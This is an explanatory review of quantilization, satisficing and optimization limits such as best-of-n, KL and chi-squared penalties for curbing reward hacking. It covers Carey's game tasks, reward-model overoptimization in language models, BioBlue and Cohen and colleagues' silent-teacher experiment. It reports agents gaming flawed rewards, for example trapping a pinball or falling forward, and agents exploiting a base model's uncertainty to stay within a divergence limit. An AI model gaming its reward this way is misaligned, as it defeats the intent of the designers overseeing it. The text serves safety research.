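Few real tasks let an agent collect reward by staying in one place. In other tasks, choosing at random among high-scoring policies doesn't reliably avoid false reward, because the policies may all get their reward from the same false state. Everitt and colleagues instead require the candidate policies to draw their reward from separate sets of states. They prove a weaker guarantee for this version, which they describe as unsuitable for practical use.

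A test of the idea used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest learned value, and the softmax version spreads its choices more widely.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
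|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers did better in every case, but their results varied widely between runs because some runs settled on the false tile. With one goal tile, an agent that follows the rule exactly should pick that tile half the time and average 0.45 at any of the three thresholds. The measured averages are lower, two of them much lower, so the trained agents can't have followed the rule closely. The broader idea of hedging against overestimated scores by spreading choices over several high-scoring options is still in use, for example in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

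### When the metric can also underrate actions

The proof of the 1/q bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so the metric may overrate an action but never underrate it. Carey (2019) drops this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* In his framework, an action's true value is its score plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the base's average hidden reward is at least −k. Carey compares the true value that each rule can guarantee.

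**Hidden rewards with an upper limit.** If no hidden reward exceeds c, a quantilizer guarantees at least

average score − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q,

and no other rule that stays within the base's actions guarantees more if the designer picks the right q. With c = 0 this is Taylor's original result. A positive c weakens it quickly. At q = 0.1 and k = 8, the guarantee is 80 below the average score when c = 0 but 980 below it when c = 100. The reason is that good surprises in the base may have been offsetting bad ones, and the quantilizer may keep the bad ones and discard the good.

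**Hidden rewards with only a lower limit.** Suppose actions can be at most 800 worse than they look but might be better by any amount. Maximizing profit in the factory then guarantees 2,600 − 800 = 1,800, and with k = 8, imitating the managers guarantees 1,894. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 guarantees 2,320 − 800 = 1,520, because every plan it selects could be 800 worse than it looks while the plans it rejects are better than they look. Carey shows that either pure maximizing or pure imitation gives the best guarantee here.

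If hidden rewards have no limits, only exact imitation of the base distribution guarantees a limit on how much worse than the base an agent can do. Suppose the base distribution gives each of two actions a probability of one half, and an agent takes the first 60 percent of the time. If the first has a hidden reward of −M and the second +M, the base averages zero but the agent loses 0.2M on average, and an adversary can make M arbitrarily large.

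Deciding which case applies to a real task takes judgment. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Everyday decisions might be like this if their long-run effects are large and a very capable agent can predict them. For a contained task such as planning production at a factory, an upper limit on pleasant surprises seems reasonable.

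### Three game tasks

Carey also ran an early test with human demonstrations. He modified three standard simulated games so that the reward the agent received differed from the intended reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Reward the agent received | True reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
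| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey played Mountain Car himself, recorded demonstrations of Hopper with a student volunteer in about four hours, and took demonstrations of the pinball games from a public dataset. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by the reward the agent would receive and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q. He compared it with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the flawed reward.

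The quantilizers beat the optimizers on all three tasks, but so did plain imitation, so the comparison between quantilizers and imitation is more informative. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, while those with larger q barely improved on it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper. The paper is also inconsistent about which values of q it tested. The text gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the only value that clearly beat imitation is outside the range in the text.

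The theory didn't predict the pattern either. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games with an upper limit on the hidden reward, so quantilization should have done best there. A shortage of data may partly explain this, since the top 1 percent of demonstrations is about 38 in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Carey mentions two related sources of error. The networks had only samples from the base, and they only approximated the selection they were trained to copy. With five training runs per method, the experiment shows that quantilizers can avoid some crude exploits but doesn't establish whether they usually improve on imitation.

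### Where a trusted base could come from

LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment on Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs calls training a quantilizer an open problem. A model that imitates people is the obvious candidate for the base distribution. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests asking a language model how a good person would carry out the task, drawing 1/q answers and returning the one that scores best. This isn't exactly Taylor's procedure, but it has the same cap on each action's probability, since an action can't be returned more often than it appears in the draws.

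The model might imitate the wrong person. Someone who believes they are good may not be, and asking the model for an "extremely capable" person could lead it to imitate someone who can do more damage. Jermyn worries most about small values of q, because the best of very many answers could come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant biologist.

A predictive model can also differ from the people it predicts. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) warn about the usual practice of keeping an agent close to a purely predictive base. Such a base can mislead, for example, when it is unsure. Suppose a person would take a particular disastrous action once in a billion decisions, but a model trained on limited data gives it a chance of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer at q = 0.01 could then take it once in 100 decisions, ten million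 times as often as the person would. The 1/q bound still holds, but it applies to the model's probability of the action rather than the person's.

If the base distribution were a uniform choice from a list, an agent could get around the cap by listing a thousand trivial variations of one dangerous action. If the probabilities come from a trusted source, the original action's probability is split across the variations, so together they are no more likely than before.

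### Setting q

Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) presents the method as a response to Goodhart's law. The designer assumes that the metric overrates the base's actions by at most k on average, and wants the best guaranteed result. That suggests choosing the q that maximizes the quantilizer's average score minus k/q. If the best guarantee is negative, the agent should do nothing.

| q | Average profit | Guarantee if k = 8 | Guarantee if k = 20 |
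|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,902 | 1,894 | 1,882 |
| 0.5 | 2,104 | 2,088 | 2,064 |
| 0.2 | 2,260 | 2,220 | 2,160 |
| 0.1 | 2,320 | 2,240 | 2,120 |
| 0.05 | 2,440 | 2,280 | 2,040 |
| 0.01 | 2,600 | 1,800 | 600 |

In the factory, the best q is 0.05 if k is 8 and 0.2 if k is 20. If k is above about 202, the planner should copy the managers.

Finding k is difficult. A designer could carefully check a sample of the base's actions and compare their true worth with their scores, but rare harms are easy to miss. An audit of 100 of the managers' decisions has a 37 percent chance of including none of the damaging plans, which would make it look as if k is zero and q can be as small as the designer likes.

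An alternative is to keep every action that scores within a set percentage of the best. With a margin of 10 percent, the factory would keep the plans that earn 2,600 and 2,400, which amounts to q = 0.05. With a margin of 5 percent, it would keep only the damaging plan, which earns 2,600. This rule is less likely to admit mediocre plans, but its q depends on how many actions score near the top, so the designer can't fix the bound in advance.

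### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer limited to about log₂(1/q) bits of output, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 10 bits at q = 1/1,024.

The critics argue that a quantilizer with q near 1/2^n and an optimizer limited to n bits perform equally well, up to a constant number of extra bits. Suppose the base picks strategies by generating random computer programs, so that a strategy n bits long has a chance of about 1 in 2^n. The best strategy of that length then makes up about that share of the base, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must do at least as well. Conversely, suppose the optimizer can choose from a fixed list of strategies drawn at random from the base. A strategy from the top 1/2^n will probably appear within the first few multiples of 2^n entries, and the optimizer needs only about n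 bits to name its position. Safety researchers had already found restricting an AI's outputs inadequate, so the critics conclude that quantilization is inadequate too.

The mathematics seems right, but the conclusion depends on the base distribution. If the base consists of random programs, a few dozen bits of selection can be enough to specify a short program that does something drastic. If it consists of human behavior, selection only picks among things people might do. Suppose people steering a robot with a joystick manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 applies two bits of selection, which is enough to pick the best of four human attempts but not to invent a new way of controlling the robot. Limiting the bits is therefore useful if the options in the base are safe.

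Jermyn instead concludes from the same count that the advantage is small for the computation it takes. Each extra bit doubles the number of samples, so ten bits take about 1,000 samples and twenty take about a million. He suspects that a larger model with more training would be a better use of the computation. One commenter on his post replied that designers could train a second model on the selected answers, so they would need to do the sampling only once. Another suggested training the base on examples labeled with their rewards, then asking it directly for behavior in the top 5 percent.

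### Tasks that people rarely accomplish

The cap on how much more likely harmful actions can become also applies to good ones. If people would find a cure for some disease in one attempt out of a million, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 would find it in at most one out of 10,000. To succeed half the time, it would need a q of two in a million or less. Even at two in a million, the bound allows harmful actions to become up to 500,000 times as likely as they are when people act.

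Quantilization also preserves the relative probabilities of the actions it keeps. If cures and disasters both score near the top, and the base distribution produces one disaster for every ten cures, the quantilizer will too. Quantilization can therefore help only when harmless high scorers greatly outnumber harmful ones, as Everitt and colleagues conclude. They think the boat race may be such a case, because going in circles scored only about 20 percent more than winning, and there are many ways to win.

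More generally, Jermyn objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more capable. One reply was that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that don't start from human behavior at all, since they are meant to be safer than those systems on tasks where the base is safe and mild selection is enough. MIRI also mentions targeted-impact quantilization, a variant that would have a large effect only in one restricted domain, but Jermyn couldn't see how it escapes the trade-off.

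A more ambitious suggestion in the same discussion is to feed the selected outputs back into the model, so that its ordinary output gradually improves with only mild selection in each round. But the cap compounds over rounds, as it does over successive choices, so ten rounds at q = 0.5 could make an action 1,024 times as likely as it was for the people the model first imitated. Jermyn doubted that small steps would help, since a continuous path could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system.

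## Thresholds and limits on optimization in language models: the measured results

Developers of language models already use limits that resemble quantilization. The base is a model that predicts human text, the metric is a learned score, and the developer decides how far optimizing for the score may move the model's answers away from the base. Researchers have measured what happens as the optimization gets stronger, so language models provide much of the evidence on whether such limits work.

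### Three ways to use a learned score

The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual method. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the scores r until they fit the choices people made, on the assumption that

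chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

An answer that scores 2 points higher than another should therefore win 88 percent of comparisons. A reward model is a proxy metric, like the factory's profit figure, but it has no written definition that someone could check for omissions.

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, which Jermyn suggested for approximating a quantilizer with a language model. It draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. It has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n but is less selective. The best of 10 answers comes from the top tenth of the base distribution 65 percent of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always draws from that tenth.

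The other common way is to retrain the model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the original. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new probabilities P(x) with the base probabilities Q(x):

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

KL divergence is measured in nats. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a smaller β allows a larger departure from the base model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

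The KL penalty limits an average over all answers, so it does not cap how much more likely any one answer can become, as the 1/q bound does for a quantilizer. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer one time in a million. Training could raise that to one time in ten with a KL divergence of only about 1.06 nats. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has a q of about 0.35, so it could raise the chance to at most 2.9 in a million.

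The same difference appears in the factory example. The next table uses the managers' past choices as the base and sets β so that the KL-penalized planner and the quantilizer both diverge from it by 2.3 nats.

| Rule | Chance of the damaging plan | Average profit | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the managers | 1% | 1,902 | 1,894 |
| Best of 10 | 9.6% | 2,278 | 2,201 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% | 2,320 | 2,240 |
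| KL penalty | 47% | 2,433 | 2,058 |

The KL penalty gets the most profit for a given divergence by concentrating on the rare plan with the highest score. This is an advantage if the score is right, but dangerous otherwise.

A KL limit keeps impossible actions impossible, since the divergence would otherwise be infinite. Some other measures of distance do much worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a designer limits the total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, only the actions that maximize the metric become more likely.

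### More optimization helps, then hurts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive to collect, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label training data for a proxy reward model, then optimized the proxy while tracking the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) summarizes their finding that the gold score improves for a while and then often begins to fall, even as the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxy models and more training data reduce the problem.

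According to a forum post also called *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the design made it possible to measure the fall precisely, and simple formulas fit the curves surprisingly well. But the gold model is itself a neural network, so the experiment shows how one learned score fails to track another. This may understate how badly a learned score fails to track people's judgments.

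Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why best-of-n follows this pattern. A larger n makes it more likely that at least one draw is good, but it also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base's answers, the average error on the answers best-of-n returns can be as large as √n × ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.01, that is at most 0.1 when n is 100. When n is 10,000, the bound reaches 1, which is already the largest possible error. They also construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate.

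Their experiments used school and competition mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. This table shows how much selection changed the accuracy of a small model, Phi-3-Mini, on the school problems, as a percentage of its accuracy without selection. "Pessimism" is an alternative that Huang and colleagues propose.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
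| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, picking the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first one. With the two strongest, it worked well and pessimism did not improve on it. The quality of the reward model mattered more here than the selection rule. The comparison also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned its penalty but kept the number of answers fixed at 8,192. They note that many of the differences across their tests are not statistically significant.

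Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-n and several related rules, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which pattern occurs depends on how the true reward varies with the proxy score.

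For example, suppose an answer's true reward equals its percentile on the proxy score, except that the top 5 percent have a true reward of zero. A single random answer has an average true reward of 0.45. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of four raises the average to 0.62, the peak, but picking from 50 lowers it to 0.07. A designer who knew only the proxy scores would have no reason to stop at four.

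Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the point where further optimization starts to lower true reward. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n that picks randomly among the n answers but favors those with higher proxy scores. In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the proxy's ranking of the top answers. Even when only the top 5 percent were reversed, the tuned soft version produced about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. In a more realistic test with trained reward models, true reward rose and then fell in some runs, and HedgeTune again found the peak. In other runs, the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best choice was to use the base model without optimization.

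HedgeTune needs true scores for calibration, which a designer could get from a slower, better reward model. If that model misses the same flaws as the proxy, HedgeTune will misplace the peak. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the finished system with adversarial prompts, safety tests, and human judgments not used in training.

### A penalty that restores the cap

The KL-penalized policy is sensitive to the choice of β because β appears in an exponential. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the effect of using a proxy instead of the true reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, and gives this as a reason to combine several reward models.

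Pessimism, the alternative in the table above, uses a different penalty. It is based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in each answer's probability relative to the base. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer the probability

base probability × (score − λ)/β,

or zero if the score is below λ, where λ is the cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is close to a quantilizer. Both drop the low-scoring answers, but a quantilizer multiplies the rest by the same factor, while this rule multiplies them by a factor that rises in a straight line with the score.

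The straight-line relationship again limits how much an answer's probability can grow. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as under the base. With the same β, a KL penalty allows a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. In the factory example, a chi-squared penalty with β = 52 keeps the three most profitable plans and chooses the damaging one 11.5 percent of the time, for an average true worth of 2,215. This result is much closer to the quantilizer's than to the KL penalty's.

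Huang and colleagues prove that their method's performance won't drop below a certain level, however many answers it draws. With best-of-n, the number of answers drawn sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Their method separates the two, so a developer can use more computation without optimizing harder.

### Training toward a level

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) built targets into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Developers often add together several reward models, each covering one aspect of language quality, and have to decide how much weight to give each. Each model is informative only up to some level. The study found that correlations between the reward models significantly affect where these levels lie, so a developer can't safely find each one in isolation.

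The method turns the levels into constraints, so that training doesn't push any score past the point where it stops being useful, and the weights adjust automatically. Moskovitz and colleagues also show how to search for the levels during a single training run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a simpler procedure, used in a reimplementation with one reward model. The first step is to train a model without any KL penalty and plot the proxy score against a gold score to see where they diverge. The second is to train a new model to stay as close as possible to the base model while its reward reaches that level.

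This combines a two-sided goal, like a factory planner's instruction to hit a profit of exactly 2,000, with a preference for familiar behavior. The policy that reaches a given average reward with the least KL divergence has the same exponential form as the policy under the ordinary KL penalty, so the target only determines how strong the exponential is. In the factory example, a planner with an average profit target of 2,000 chooses the damaging plan 3 percent of the time. With a target of 2,433, the planner chooses it 47 percent of the time, as in the earlier table. The target is a better control than β if the developer knows where the score stops being informative, but it doesn't cap the score of any single answer.

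### SITAlign

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) names Simon as its inspiration. Its method, SITAlign, works while the model is writing, so it needs no retraining of that model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let Q₁ be the main reward that the finished answer can expect after a given token, and let Q₂ to Q_N be the expected values of the other rewards. At each step SITAlign chooses token probabilities to

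maximize average Q₁ − β₁ × KL

subject to average Qᵢ ≥ βᵢ for every other reward i.

Here β₁ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the base, and β₂ to β_N are the thresholds.

To show that reaching a threshold can be enough, the researchers generated 20 answers to each test prompt about safety, scored them with a reward model for harmlessness, and asked GPT-4 whether each answer was harmless. Scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless, so raising scores further could do little to improve harmlessness.

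With helpfulness as the main reward and harmlessness held to a threshold, SITAlign was more helpful than a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the two. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the baseline model's, and SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3 percent higher. The weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness, as one would expect, since it keeps maximizing it. Both methods refused to say which tools one would need to dismember a body, but SITAlign also suggested that anyone with a lawful reason to dispose of remains should consult a funeral director.

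SITAlign satisfices only the secondary rewards. It still maximizes the main reward, limited only by the thresholds and the KL penalty, so a flaw in the helpfulness score is as exploitable as before. The paper attributes this arrangement to Simon, but his rule for several needs doesn't maximize any of them. SITAlign is closer to the factory planner who maximizes profit while treating a contract as binding.

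The thresholds also apply to averages. At any one step, the average could be −12 with a third of the probability on tokens leading to answers that score −36 and the rest on tokens leading to answers that score 0. The 90 percent figure comes from unoptimized answers. Under strong optimization for the main reward, answers that score just above −12 might be of a different kind and less often harmless. GPT-4 helped to justify the threshold and then judged the results, so any consistent error in its judgments would affect both. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization.

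Training can also maximize one reward while keeping others above minimum levels. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies whether this kind of training settles on a solution. Even if it does, a developer still has to choose the right thresholds.

### Holding a quantity at a set level

In all these methods, the target is part of the selection rule or the training objective. A user might instead tell a model to keep a quantity at a certain level. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models tasks of this kind, based on biology and economics, with the state of the world in a simplified format. In the homeostasis tasks, each quantity has a target value and too much of it is undesirable, as with body temperature. In the balancing tasks, more of each quantity is better, but the model should not pursue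 one and neglect the others.

Their follow-up post, *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, reports that over long runs, models "occasionally" switched to maximizing a single objective without limit. The runs went wrong at different times, but the models usually behaved in a similar way afterward. A simple arithmetic slip is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it would tend to correct itself at the next step.

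Even an occasional switch matters if the model rarely switches back. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching at each step, it would complete a 100-step test without switching about 90 percent of the time, but a 5,000-step test less than 1 percent of the time. A short test could make the model look reliable. The results are a reason not to rely on an instruction alone to impose a target, but they are weaker evidence about models whose training included one.

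### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a strong KL penalty can fail to keep a model from being optimized past the peak, although the experiments on over-optimization suggest that a strong enough penalty should work. Whether it fails depends on how quickly larger errors in the reward model become rarer, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

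Suppose the chance that an answer from the base model scores above t is 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. The average score is then 1.5. An agent could raise the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent, which would add about 15 to the average with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base model. It could instead raise the chance of scoring above a million from 10^−18 to 1 in 100,000, which would also add about 15 but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By aiming for ever rarer and higher scores, the agent can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence. If those scores are errors, its true performance is no better than the base model's.

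Training toward a target reward and capping the average reward both have the same weakness. A model can reach a target average with the least KL divergence by taking a tiny chance of an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues point out that once the average is close to its cap, the agent can gain only by reducing its KL divergence, which pushes it toward rare, extreme errors. Capping the score of each answer prevents this, but it suits a chatbot better than a stock-trading agent, which would then have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

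They also consider an agent that picks at random among answers above a threshold, and suggest that this could model a satisficer. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, raising the threshold far enough brings the average quality back to that of the base, because an extremely high score is almost always due to one huge error. The same applies to a quantilizer as q approaches zero. The agent gains nothing from its selection but does no worse than the base, which is a milder failure than the word "catastrophic" suggests. If errors and harm are correlated, the result can be worse.

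Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with one of them. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1 percent of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence from the base model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so it was a very poor exploit. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and future reward models may behave differently.

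Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. If they are also independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty should lead to better and better answers, but Gao and colleagues didn't observe this. Kwa and colleagues think the reason is that errors and quality are related. In one of their examples, the reward model is right on average about answers of every quality but makes errors only on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers that it overrates, so selecting the highest-scoring answers gains nothing.

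The chi-squared penalty addresses part of this objection. For the shift to scores above a million, it would be about 50 million, compared with 0.0003 for the KL penalty, because it squares the very large change in probability. In general, it limits how far an agent can raise its average score as long as the base's scores have a finite variance. It doesn't help when the errors depend on quality and the base model already produces the overrated answers fairly often.

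### Staying close to an imitator

Each of these limits, like a quantilizer's cap, works only as well as the base model imitates people. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem that shows how an agent could exploit the imitator's uncertainty about what people would do.

The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes identical predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts reward-maximizing actions. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes reward therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training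 data doesn't raise this limit, though the agent has to wait for a slightly more complicated event.

No real model reasons in this way, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversations where Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent could depart from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the allowed departure, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing it used almost none.

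GPT-3.5 chose the base model's conversations over the agent's 85 percent of the time when the agent's divergence from the base model was limited to 10 nats, and 89 percent of the time when the limit was 20. A limit of 10 nats should allow behavior that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, as the agent did, so the agent's behavior had probably diverged more from people's than from the base model's. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit the total divergence of a conversation instead of the average per token.

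The experiment is small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also doesn't test the claim that the highest-reward policies are simple, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. But it does show an agent turning a behavior that people rarely exhibit into a habit while staying within its limit.

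A chi-squared penalty wouldn't solve this problem, because its cap, like a quantilizer's, applies to the model's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives two actions chances of 70 and 30 percent and another gives 50 and 50, the imitator uses 50 and 30, and asks a person for help the remaining 20 percent of the time. If the true hypothesis is in the set, an action the person would never take gets a probability of zero, and no agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it.

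Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. Using several models in place of the full set of hypotheses might be a start. But where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behavior could limit a system capable of doing much better than people.
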